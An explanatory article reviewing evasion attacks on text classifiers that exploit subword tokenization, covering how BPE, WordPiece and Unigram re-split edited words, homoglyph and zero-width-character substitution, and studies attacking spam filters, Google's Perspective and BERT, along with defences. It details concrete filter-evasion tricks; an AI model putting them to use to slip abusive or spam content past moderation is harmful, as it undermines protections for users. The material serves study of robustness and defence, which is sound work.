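# Attacks on text classifiers that exploit subword tokenization

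## How text becomes tokens, and why one character matters

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a few classes. For example, it may label email as spam or legitimate, comments as abusive or acceptable, or essays as written by people or machines. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate with numbers, so they must first turn text into numbers. This step, called tokenization, cuts the text into tokens, the smallest units the network works with. Each token has its own number and its own learned vector, a list of values that training has adjusted to suit the task.

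Early systems mostly treated whole words as tokens. Current ones use a subword tokenizer, a program that cuts text into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes subword techniques as close to universal in modern language models.

A subword tokenizer matches strings exactly, which attackers can exploit. A person who sees "lottery" with a stray letter in front of it still reads "lottery", but the tokenizer may split the altered string into tokens that have nothing in common with the original ones. The classifier then computes its verdict from the new tokens. Spammers were disguising words well before subword tokenizers existed, and the same kind of edit now works, to very different degrees, against toxicity filters, detectors of AI-written text and the spam filters on phones.

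### From characters to a verdict

When the message "You won the lottery" reaches a spam filter, the computer holds it as a sequence of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The Latin letter "a" has the code point U+0061 (97 in decimal), and the Cyrillic letter "а" has U+0430 (1,072). The two letters are homoglyphs, meaning that they have different code points but look the same in most typefaces. Unicode also contains invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which are valid but display nothing.

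To store or send text, a computer converts code points into bytes, nearly always by the rules of the internet standard UTF-8. The number of bytes depends on the code point. Plain English letters, digits and punctuation marks take one byte each (Yergeau, 2003, *UTF-8*). Code points from U+0080 to U+07FF, a range that includes Cyrillic, take two (Yergeau, 1998, *UTF-8*, an earlier version of the standard). The Latin "a" is therefore the single byte 61 in hexadecimal, while its Cyrillic lookalike is the two bytes D0 B0. A zero-width space takes three bytes.

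Next the program cleans the text and splits it into words. Much of the research on these attacks concerns BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt into classifiers by training it further on labelled examples. According to the documentation of an open-source language toolkit, Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, BERT's cleaning step removes control characters, reduces all whitespace to single spaces and makes each punctuation mark a separate token. For the versions of BERT that ignore capital letters, it also lower-cases the text and strips accents. This is a mild form of normalization, which rewrites text so that different encodings of the same text become identical. The documentation warns against skipping this step, because these versions have only lower-case entries in their vocabulary and would receive every capitalized word as an unknown token.

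The subword tokenizer cuts each word into entries from its vocabulary and replaces each entry with its number. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019). The network replaces each number with that token's learned vector and adds two more vectors, one for the token's position in the sequence and one that marks which of two input texts the token belongs to. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 values, and twelve layers then mix the vectors so that each reflects its neighbours.

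BERT places a special marker at the front of every input, and the final vector at the marker's position stands for the whole text. If C is that vector, and W is a table of weights with one row for each class, the classifier computes

softmax(C Wᵀ),

where the product gives one score per class and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Take some invented numbers. A message with a spam score of 2.0 and a legitimate score of 0.5 has an 82% probability of being spam. If an edit to one word brings the spam score down to 0.2, the probability falls to 43%, and a filter that blocks at one half lets the message through. The attacker has no need to wipe out all the evidence of spam, only enough of it to cross the threshold.

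The tokenizer replaces text with numbers, and nothing in those numbers records that "lottery" and "slottery" have seven letters in common. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, gives the example of "Hello World", which the same vocabulary can split in several ways. Split as "Hell", "o", "world", it becomes 13586, 137 and 255. Split as "H", "ello", "world", it becomes 320, 7363 and 255. The text is the same, but the two sequences share only the number for "world". Kudo notes that a translation network treats them as completely different inputs. The network can learn that they mean the same thing, but only if it is trained on both.

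An edit that splits one token into two also moves every later token in the message along by one position, so each receives a different position vector. The effect is probably slight compared with that of the changed tokens.

### Why subwords replaced whole words

If cutting words into pieces causes this trouble, one might ask why anybody does it. The answer comes from machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, started from the fact that the translation networks of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and that no language stays within such a limit. A word outside the vocabulary became an unknown token, the same one for every such word, and its meaning was lost. They counted what different units would require for the German half of a training corpus, and how many tokens in a separate test text would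 still be unknown:

| Unit | Vocabulary entries | Length of the training text | Unknown tokens in the test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 1,750,000 | 100 million tokens | 1,079 |
| Single characters | 3,000 | 550 million tokens | 0 |
| BPE subwords | 63,000 | 112 million tokens | 0 |

A vocabulary of whole words has to be huge and still misses some words. Splitting text into characters covers every word, but it makes the text 5.5 times as long, and a network has to do more computation on longer input. A single letter also carries little meaning. Subwords covered every word in this test and made the text 12% longer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the saving over bytes with the phrase "This is some text", which is 17 bytes long but takes four tokens in the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

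A bigger word list would not have solved the problem, because most entries in a big list are rare. In the corpus of Sennrich and colleagues, the word at frequency rank 50,000 appeared 60 times, and the word at rank 500,000 appeared only twice, which gives a network very little to learn a vector from. One of their systems gave each of the 500,000 most frequent words its own token and split all other words into pairs of characters. Its translations got much worse towards rank 500,000, then recovered past that rank, where the splitting began. A token is of little use if it rarely appeared in the training data, and this also applies to the odd pieces that turn up only when somebody tampers with a word.

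The case for subwords also depends on the pieces having meaning. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives a typical example of a good split. BERT's tokenizer divides "lossless" into "loss" and "less", and a reader who had never seen the word could work out its meaning from the two pieces. Sennrich and colleagues looked through 100 rare words in their German data and found 56 compounds, 21 names and a handful of loanwords and regular derivations, nearly all of which can be translated piece by piece. But a deliberately damaged word splits into whatever pieces the vocabulary happens to match, whether or not they mean anything.

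Neural networks can handle words split at unnatural points. Sennrich and colleagues saw correct translations built from pieces that ignored the structure of the German word, such as "Forsch", "ungsinstitu" and "ten" for research institutes, and they report that their models were robust to words split too finely. But the same tokenizer would have split those ordinary words the same way throughout training, whereas an attacker looks for a split that did not appear in training.

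### Three rules for cutting a word

Nearly all the classifiers in the attack literature use one of three subword tokenizers: BPE, WordPiece or Unigram. Each builds its vocabulary from a large body of text during training, then uses a rule to split new text into tokens. The attacks happen after the vocabulary is fixed, so the splitting rule matters most.

**BPE**, short for byte-pair encoding, began as a method of data compression. In training, it starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats. The result is an ordered list of merges. To cut a new word:

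1. Split the word into single characters.
2. Take the first merge on the list and apply it wherever its two pieces stand side by side.
3. Go on to the next merge, and so on to the end of the list. The pieces that remain are the tokens.

In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, a tokenizer trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" learns to join l and o, then "lo" and w, and separately to build the ending "er". It has never met "lower", and it cuts the word into "low" and "er". GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a widely used relative of BERT, both have BPE tokenizers, as Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* records. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts models and publishes a standard library for running them.)

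Merging can leave intermediate pieces in the vocabulary that never appear alone in the tokenized training text. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which their tokenizer built on its way to "safeguard". Every "safeguar" in the training text was merged into "safeguard", so the translation network never received the shorter piece by itself. They found no such pieces in their test text and thought the problem would be easy to fix. But ordinary text rarely contains a word that starts with "safeguar" and is then misspelled, whereas changing the last letter of "safeguard" could produce the unseen piece.

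**WordPiece** is BERT's tokenizer. Its training resembles that of BPE, but it keeps only the final vocabulary and throws the merges away. It cuts a word by taking the longest match from the left:

1. Start at the first character of the word.
2. Find the longest vocabulary entry that matches the text from this point on, and output it.
3. Move to the character after it and repeat until the word is used up.
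4. If at some point no entry matches, discard the pieces and output one unknown token for the entire word.

WordPiece has separate entries for pieces that begin a word and pieces that continue one. BERT's vocabulary marks continuing pieces with two hash signs, so "lossless" becomes "loss" and "##less". The same letters are therefore a different token, with a different vector, at the start of a word than later in one.

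Because of the fourth step, changing one character can make a whole string unknown. Song and colleagues give the example of a small vocabulary that splits "abcdz" into "a", "b", "c" and "dz". If the final z is removed, no entry covers the "d" at the end, so the algorithm marks the whole string as unknown and discards the first three pieces, even though they still match.

A word's tokens depend on the splitting rule as well as the vocabulary. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* trains a small vocabulary on five words and then splits "hugs" using two different rules. Taking the longest match from the left gives "hug" and "s". Applying the merges in the order they were learned gives "hu" and "gs".

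**Unigram**, which Kudo introduced in the same 2018 paper, works from the other end. It starts with far more candidate pieces than it needs, estimates how probable each is, and removes in each round those whose loss would hurt least, perhaps a fifth of them. It never removes single characters. What remains is a vocabulary with a probability p attached to every piece. To cut a word:

1. Consider every possible way to divide the word into vocabulary entries.
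2. For each way, add up the logarithms of the probabilities of its pieces.
3. Output the cut with the highest sum.

In symbols, if S(X) is the set of all possible cuts of the text X, and a cut x consists of the pieces x₁, x₂, …, x_M, then Unigram outputs

x* = the x in S(X) that maximizes log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_M).

Kudo scores a segmentation by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which segmentation scores highest. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so each additional piece normally lowers the total, and Unigram tends to produce segmentations with few, common pieces.

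An eight-letter word can be split in 128 ways, and the number doubles with each added letter, so no practical program tries them one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard shortcut, moves through the word from left to right and keeps only the best split of the letters up to each position. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* applies it to "unhug", for which the best split is "un" followed by "hug". The language models T5 and XLNet use Unigram tokenizers.

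These methods perform similarly on ordinary text. Kudo compared translation systems that used BPE and Unigram, each trained on a single segmentation of every sentence, and found almost the same quality. A developer who looks only at accuracy on clean text therefore has no reason to consider which method to use.

### One added letter: "slottery"

The difference between the three tokenizers shows when someone edits a word, for example by adding an "s" to the front of "lottery". The example here splits "lottery" and "slottery" with each tokenizer, using invented vocabularies, merges and probabilities with far fewer entries than real ones. At first, it leaves out marks for the beginning of a word. All three tokenizers keep "lottery" as a single token.

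WordPiece looks for the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of "slottery". The whole word is not an entry, and the longest match is "slot". WordPiece outputs "slot" and then matches the remaining letters to the entry "tery", so "slottery" becomes "slot" + "tery".

Adding more forms of "lottery" to this vocabulary would not help. As long as "slot" is there, the longest match from the left will be "slot", which uses up the letters l, o and t. WordPiece never goes back to try a shorter first piece, even when that would allow a better split of the remaining letters.

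BPE arrives at the same place by another road. Let its merges run in this order: l+o, lo+t, s+lot, t+e, r+y, te+ry, lot+tery.

| Merge | "lottery" | "slottery" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o t t e r y | s l o t t e r y |
| l+o | lo t t e r y | s lo t t e r y |
| lo+t | lot t e r y | s lot t e r y |
| s+lot | lot t e r y | slot t e r y |
| t+e | lot te r y | slot te r y |
| r+y | lot te ry | slot te ry |
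| te+ry | lot tery | slot tery |
| lot+tery | lottery | slot tery |

The last merge would have restored "lottery", but it needs a separate "lot", and the third merge has already joined that to the "s". If s+lot had come last, BPE would have built "lottery" first and left the "s" on its own. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the merges, which comes from frequencies in the training text. A common word like "slot" tends to have an early merge. This edit works against BPE for some words and not others, and it is hard to tell which without looking at the merge list.

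Unigram compares totals. Let the log probabilities be −4 for "s", −9 for "lottery", −8 for "slot" and −12 for "tery". Then:

- "s" + "lottery" scores −4 − 9 = −13
- "slot" + "tery" scores −8 − 12 = −20

The higher total is −13, so Unigram outputs "s" + "lottery" and keeps the telling word whole. If these are natural logarithms, this split is about 1,100 times as probable as the other. "Slot" is a slightly more common piece than "lottery", but using it also requires "tery", which is rare.

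This protection depends on the probabilities of the pieces. If "tery" had been a common piece, with a log probability above −5, the tokenizer would have chosen the split into "slot" and "tery". The protection also depends on how the tokenizer marks the beginning of words. Many Unigram vocabularies attach the preceding space to a word's first piece, so "lottery" after a space and "lottery" after an "s" are separate entries. The protection then works only if the vocabulary also contains the entry without the space and the network has learned that both entries refer to the same thing.

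Re-segmentation is a change in how a word is split into tokens after its characters are edited, as happened to "slottery". In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) identify it as the reason altering one character can disturb a model's input more than deleting an entire word. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas altering a character can break one token into several unrelated ones. They study random noise, such as typing errors and misread scans. An attacker can choose the edit, so should do at least as well as chance.

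A classifier that receives "slot" + "tery" works from vectors learned from text about slot machines and time slots, and from words like "battery". Little in those vectors suggests a prize draw. With "s" + "lottery", the classifier still receives the token "lottery", preceded by a stray letter. This one example favours Unigram, but only measurements on real filters can show whether the advantage holds. All three tokenizers generally do not build tokens across word boundaries, so an edit inside a word re-segments only that word. An attacker may therefore need many edits to disguise a message with many suspicious words.

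### Characters outside the vocabulary

"Slottery" contains only ordinary letters, but an attacker can also use a character that was rare or absent in the tokenizer's training data. Replacing the "a" in "garden" with the Cyrillic "а" leaves the word looking the same to a reader, but any vocabulary entry that requires a Latin "a" at that position no longer matches.

*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) defines an open vocabulary as one that can represent every sequence built from a given set of basic characters. This is narrower than the reputation subword tokenizers have for handling any text. The definition doesn't guarantee that text containing other characters can be represented, and how a tokenizer handles such text depends on its design.

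A foreign letter may produce an unknown token. If the letter has no entry of its own in WordPiece's vocabulary, WordPiece replaces all of "garden" with the unknown token, and the classifier cannot distinguish it from any other word replaced this way. A character-based BPE tokenizer loses less information because, as Hugging Face explains, it marks only the unfamiliar character as unknown and keeps the pieces on either side. Those pieces will be fragments, since BPE cannot merge across the unknown character.

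The foreign letter may instead have an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because the training text contained some Russian. The tokenizer then outputs the letter as a rare token between fragments of the English word. That token almost never appeared next to such fragments in the classifier's training data, so the prediction may be no better than it would be with an unknown token. This case can be harder for a defender to detect, because a count of unknown tokens would not reveal it.

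The remaining option is to work with bytes. There are 256 byte values, so a vocabulary that contains all of them can represent any text. Byte-level BPE starts its merges from bytes. GPT-2 uses this method, and its vocabulary consists of 256 byte values, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker, for a total of 50,257 entries, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*. Other tokenizers keep characters as their basic units and use bytes only for characters missing from their vocabulary, which is called byte fallback. In either case, the Cyrillic "а" becomes the bytes D0 and B0, or a single token if the two have been merged. The word "garden" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" becomes something like "g", D0, B0, "rden".

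Bytes lose no information, so a network could in principle learn that D0 B0 between Latin letters usually stands for an "a". But it would need to see examples, and clean English text has hardly any. Using bytes therefore lets the tokenizer represent any text but still leaves the classifier vulnerable to character substitution.

The same questions apply to a zero-width space in the middle of a word, unless the cleaning step removes the character before the tokenizer runs.

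### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to a trained classifier's input that causes a wrong classification. The classifier itself stays the same, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. A typing error can look identical to an evasion attack and have the same effect on the tokens, but it is not deliberate.

A black-box attack uses only the classifier's outputs, not its internals. Some classifiers return a detailed probability, but a spammer facing a commercial filter usually learns only whether a message arrived, which is much less informative. Researchers often give their simulated attackers more information than that, so a high success rate in the laboratory may not carry over to a deployed filter.

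The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 spam messages, and 90 of those 900 get through after the attack, the attack success rate is 10%. The 100 messages that the filter originally missed don't count, because they got through without an attack.

This makes the rate a fair measure of the attack but a poor measure of how well the filter works. A second filter that catches only 400 of the 1,000 messages, and misses 40 of those once they are altered, has the same 10% rate. Yet it stops only 360 messages after the attack, while the first filter stops 810. When a study also gives the detection rate on unaltered text, the two rates are best read together.

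Since the early spam filters, every attack has had to fool the classifier while keeping the message understandable to its recipient, because an unreadable advertisement or insult has no effect. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) applies both requirements. It counts successes only among messages that the classifier detected before they were altered, and it aims to keep the altered text clear to the recipient.

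The requirement that people still understand the text limits the attacker. Each further edit can disrupt tokenization more, but it also makes the text harder to read, unless the edit is a homoglyph or an invisible character that readers won't notice. This requirement is also the easiest one for experiments to neglect, because a program can check in a fraction of a second whether a classifier changed its verdict, while checking whether people still understand the text means asking them. A success rate reported without any such check may include messages that got past the filter because they no longer made sense.

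## Disguised words in early spam and abuse filters

A typical spam filter of the early 2000s was trained by counting how often each word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail, and it scored new messages from those counts. Spammers responded by misspelling words common in spam or breaking them up with spaces and punctuation. The same tricks later worked against filters for abusive comments. The scores that researchers measured between 2005 and 2018 are now of historical interest because they come from earlier generations of filters.

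### Why losing one word can be enough

Many of these filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. For a word w, let r(w) be its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter computes

odds of spam = prior odds × r(w₁) × r(w₂) × … × r(wₙ),

where the prior odds are the odds before the filter has read anything. Suppose that the prior odds are even and that four words in a message matter. The ratios here are invented:

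| Word | Ratio | Ratio after "mortgage" becomes "m0rtgage" |
|---|---|---|
| hello | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| mortgage | 30 | 1 |
| rates | 2 | 2 |
| details | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Odds of spam** | **15** | **0.5** |
| **Probability of spam** | **94%** | **33%** |

The filter has no count for "m0rtgage", so it ignores the word, which is equivalent to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. A person can infer the word from its neighbours in "lower m0rtgage rates", but naive Bayes cannot because it scores each word independently.

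After seeing a few spam messages with "mort gage", a filter will learn to treat "mort" and "gage" as signs of spam. But there are 200 ways to replace one letter of "mortgage" with another and 17,500 ways to replace two, not counting replacements with digits or punctuation marks. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, point out that developers had to keep adding new spellings to their filters and therefore lagged behind the spammers. Handwritten patterns did not solve the problem either. Nor did generating the patterns automatically. Those that one program produced for SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, missed six of twelve disguised words taken from real spam.

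### Recovering the original word

The six misses come from *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005), in which Lee and Ng tried to undo the disguise before the message reached the filter. A hidden Markov model explains a visible sequence by a hidden one. Here the visible sequence is the text the spammer typed, and the hidden sequence is the text the spammer meant.

The model needs two kinds of probability. Transition probabilities cover which letter comes next in the intended text, and Lee and Ng derived them from a dictionary of 45,475 words, weighted by how common each word was in email. Emission probabilities cover how an intended letter appears in the typed text. An "o" usually appears as "o" but sometimes as a zero. The model can also stay on one letter while the spammer inserts stray characters, or skip a letter that the spammer left out. If o is the typed text, the model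 outputs

x* = the x that maximizes P(x) × P(o | x),

where x runs over the possible intended texts. For "m0rt*gage" the winner is "mortgage", which is a common word and requires only two plausible changes, a zero for an "o" and a stray asterisk. The model treats spaces as characters too, so it can rejoin "mort gage". The search uses the Viterbi algorithm, the same shortcut that Unigram tokenizers rely on.

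On 606 lines of real spam kept out of training, Lee and Ng's model recovered 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It did best on inserted characters (96.0%) and worst on substituted ones (90.9%). They trained the emission probabilities on only 160 hand-corrected lines, and added measures of how alike two characters look or sound so that the model could handle substitutions absent from the training data. These measures helped little, since a version that used only whether two characters were identical and what sorts of stray characters spammers insert recovered 93.1%.

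The method tended to replace unfamiliar words with similar ones from its dictionary, so that "dieting" became "editing" and "corvette" became "corbett". An added component for unknown words corrected these two errors but lowered the recovery of disguised words to 92.0%. The program was also slow. At 240 characters a second, it took ten seconds to process an email of 2,400 characters, far too long for a busy mail server. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (Lee, Jeong and Choi, 2007) simplified the model by grouping states with the same emission probabilities.

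Lee and Ng also tried detecting disguised text without recovering the original words. A filter could then block any message that contained it, since honest senders have little reason to disguise anything. A classifier that used simple features, such as the number of words missing from the dictionary, correctly told disguised lines from ordinary ones 70% of the time. A pair of hidden Markov models, one for each kind of text, reached 84%. Ordinary email is full of typing errors, odd web addresses and emoticons, which a program easily mistakes for disguise.

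### Perspective in 2017

People disguise insults to get them past abuse filters, much as spammers disguise advertisements. In early 2017 Google and its unit Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 100%. They had trained it on millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested the demonstration website on 24 February. They took nine insulting sentences that the website offered as examples and edited the insulting words by hand.

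The original sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the edited versions between 2% and 20%. Adding a dot inside one insult lowered its sentence's score from 86% to 2%. Swapping two letters lowered another sentence's score from 89% to 17%, and doubling a letter lowered a third from 84% to 20%. Putting spaces between all the letters of a word lowered a fourth from 79% to 17%.

The nine successes don't give a success rate, because the attacker in this test could try edits until one worked. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" to random changes. They also noticed that most misspelled or random words, entered alone, received the same score of 34%. A system that turns every unfamiliar word into the same unknown token would be expected to do this, but they had no access to the model and could not check.

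Perspective also raised false alarms. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the insults in the same sentences by adding "not", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Perspective seems to have relied heavily on the presence of particular words, which would explain both the false alarms and the ease of evasion. The team suggested training on altered words, checking the spelling first, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the filter. They tested none of these defences, and doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word.

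### Spaces and the word "love"

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) published a larger comparison, *All You Need is "Love"*, for which they rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research. Five worked with words and two with character n-grams, which are runs of one to five neighbouring characters. The researchers automatically altered the hateful comments in the test data, then retrained each detector on a mixture of original and altered comments, a method called adversarial training.

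They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are hateful with the share of hateful comments that the detector flags. It ranges from 0 for a detector that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect detector. The ranges below cover the two character-based and the five word-based detectors. The detectors had different training data, so the useful comparison is down each column.

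| Change to the comment | Character-based | After retraining | Word-based | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.43–0.76 | – |
| Two letters switched inside words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.71 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.35–0.67 |
| A space added inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.34–0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Common English words appended | 0.48–0.50 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.38–0.75 |

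Adding a space inside a known word turns it into two unknown words for a word-based detector, but leaves most of the character runs intact. Removing all the spaces is worse for such a detector, because the whole comment becomes a single unknown word. Retraining could not fix this, because the detector only learned very long "words" that each occur once. The character-based detectors lost some accuracy when the spaces were removed, because the runs that include a space, which mark word boundaries, disappeared. They recovered when trained on such text. Gröndahl and colleagues also found that stripping the spaces from all text, in both training and use, protected these detectors from both changes and lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

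In the naive Bayes example an unknown word was neutral, but a neural network learns a vector for the unknown token and may associate it with one class. One of the word-based detectors had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text. It looked unusually good at recognizing tweets that were offensive but not hateful, passing 89% of them, but more than 40% of the words in an average tweet of that kind were unknown to it. Disguising a hateful word therefore not only hides it from this detector but also makes the tweet look more harmless.

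In the attack that the title refers to, Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and appended the word "love". Four of the word-based detectors fell to 0.00 and the fifth to 0.01, while the character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The appended word resembles the "good words" that spammers had long added to look legitimate. Adding it doesn't alter any existing token, so a better tokenizer cannot stop this part of the attack. The classifier weighs all the evidence in a comment together, so a kind word can offset an insult even though the comment is still insulting.

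No readers took part in the study. The researchers argued that people can work out English text without spaces, which is plausible for a short comment, but conceded that it is noticeably harder to read.

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested Perspective with the edits from 2017. The same nine edited sentences now scored between 38% and 94%, and they concluded that Google had updated the system. Removing the spaces and adding "love" still lowered every sentence's score to 37% or less, which Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

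### Letting a program choose the edit

Hosseini and colleagues chose their edits by hand, and Gröndahl and colleagues applied theirs to whole comments without considering which words mattered to the classifier. Three other projects from the same period automated the choice of edits.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a classifier's gradient, which shows how its error would respond to a small change in each part of the input, to estimate which character change would increase the error most. This requires full access to the model. Against a character-based classifier that sorted news articles into four topics, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time, while the median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Adversarial training with HotFlip's own edits cut the success rate to 69.32%, but training with randomly chosen edits cut it only to 95.63%. The results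 also show that character-based models, which do well against simpler changes, can still be vulnerable to chosen ones. Such a model computes a vector for any string, and changing one letter can move that vector close to those of unrelated words. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one letter of "local", the nearest words to the result included "moral" and "coral".

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. It ranks the words of a text by their effect on the score and misspells the most influential ones. Across eight datasets, this removed an average of 68% of a word-based network's accuracy and about 48% of a character-based network's, while misspelling randomly chosen words removed 7% and 11%. On a collection of spam and legitimate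 email from Enron, the word-based network's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. The kind of misspelling hardly mattered, because nearly all of them led to the same unknown token. These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 changed characters per text, and the news items in one dataset averaged only 41 words.

TextBugger added a choice among five kinds of edit, including replacing a word with a near-synonym, and kept whichever lowered the score most. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) tested it against commercial services in *TextBugger*. Against Perspective, it succeeded on 60.1% of the comments and changed 5.6% of their words, whereas DeepWordBug succeeded on 33.5% and changed 10%. So the updated Perspective resisted the fixed list of edits from 2017 far better than edits chosen against its current scores. Human readers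 labelled 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. A spell checker reduced TextBugger's success against Perspective to 35.6%. Adversarial training, which Li and colleagues could test only on their own models, reduced its success on toxic comments from 82–95% to 11–28%. They warned that this defence depends on knowing the attack in advance.

### What subwords were expected to fix

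Perspective has changed since these tests and a 2021 test with invisible characters. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a replacement model that reads bytes and learns how to group them. They wanted one model for many languages and considered fixed vocabularies vulnerable to misspellings and deliberate disguise. The new model did at least as well as strong alternatives on their tests of disguised but readable text, though they did not consider the problem fully solved. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Spam filters have also changed, and current ones on phones need separate tests.

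Most developers of text classifiers moved from whole words to subwords rather than to bytes. Subwords promised to remove the weakness that the early attacks all exploited, because a subword tokenizer can usually pass on some pieces of an unfamiliar spelling instead of a single unknown token. With a suitable vocabulary, "refinancex" becomes "refinance" and "x", so the classifier still receives the telling word. But an edit can break a word into misleading pieces, as the added "s" in "slottery" did with WordPiece and BPE.

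## One wrong letter against BERT, and defences that limit the attacker's options

BERT's subword tokenizer did not protect it from misspellings. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) used a program to change one letter in each of a set of movie reviews, and BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. A model that treated whole words as tokens lost less than half as much accuracy. The team explained that an attacker can give BERT many more distinct inputs to misclassify. Several later defences reduce the number of inputs an attacker can produce or limit how much a few edits can change the classifier's output, and some have a mathematical guarantee.

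### One letter in a movie review

The reviews were single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection, and the classifier labelled each one positive or negative. The program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of any word, or edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters. These limits come from studies of reading, which found that people can understand words with jumbled insides if both ends are intact. In one example, changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" switched the classifier's label from positive to negative.

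For each review, the program tried the permitted edits one by one until one changed the classifier's label or none were left. To make two edits, it kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tried every edit to the remaining words. The accuracy under attack is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly under every edit tried. This is the worst-case accuracy for one edit, but the worst case for two edits may be lower because the program did not try every pair.

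| What the model reads | Accuracy, no edits | One edit | Two edits | Attack success rate, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |

Random guessing would get about half of these reviews right, so one edit made BERT slightly worse than chance. The success rates in the last column are calculated from the accuracies and account for how accurate each model was before the attack.

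The misspellings hardly affected human readers. In a check of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still conveyed their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. BERT did similarly badly on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% with one edit and to 31.0% with two.

### Why whole words held up better

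This is the opposite of what subwords were expected to do. The whole-word model converts nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" into the same unknown token. If it still classifies the review as positive with that token in place of "beautiful", almost no misspelling of the word will change the result, so the attacker in effect gets one attempt per word. BERT receives a different sequence of tokens for each misspelling, and the attacker needs only one that changes the classification.

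The number of attempts also depends on the kind of edit. Under the experiment's rules, there are 6 ways to swap letters in "beautiful", 7 ways to drop one, a few dozen ways to hit a neighbouring key and about 200 ways to add a letter. BERT's accuracy fell as the number of possible edits rose. It was 64.1% when the program could only swap letters, 59.2% when it could only drop them, 54.3% for keyboard slips and 46.2% for additions.

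BERT is a different and much larger network than the whole-word model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of tokenization. The other three models share one design, and among them the character-based model was about twice as easy to fool as the whole-word model, which supports the explanation. Gröndahl and colleagues saw the opposite order, but they applied fixed changes to every comment, and an attacker benefits from more options only when searching for an edit that works.

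Pruthi and colleagues measured the number of options with a quantity they named sensitivity. Take a sentence s and its n edited versions s₁, …, sₙ, and let V(sᵢ) be the sequence of token numbers that the classifier receives for version i. Then

sensitivity = the average over sentences of (number of different sequences among V(s₁), …, V(sₙ)) / n.

If only drops and swaps are allowed, "movie" can become "mvie", "moie", "move", "mvoie" or "moive". A whole-word model has an entry for "move" and maps the other four to the unknown token, so the five edits produce two distinct inputs and the sensitivity is 2/5 = 0.4. BERT's tokenizer produces a different sequence for each edit, so its sensitivity is 5/5 = 1.

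### Correcting the word before classifying it

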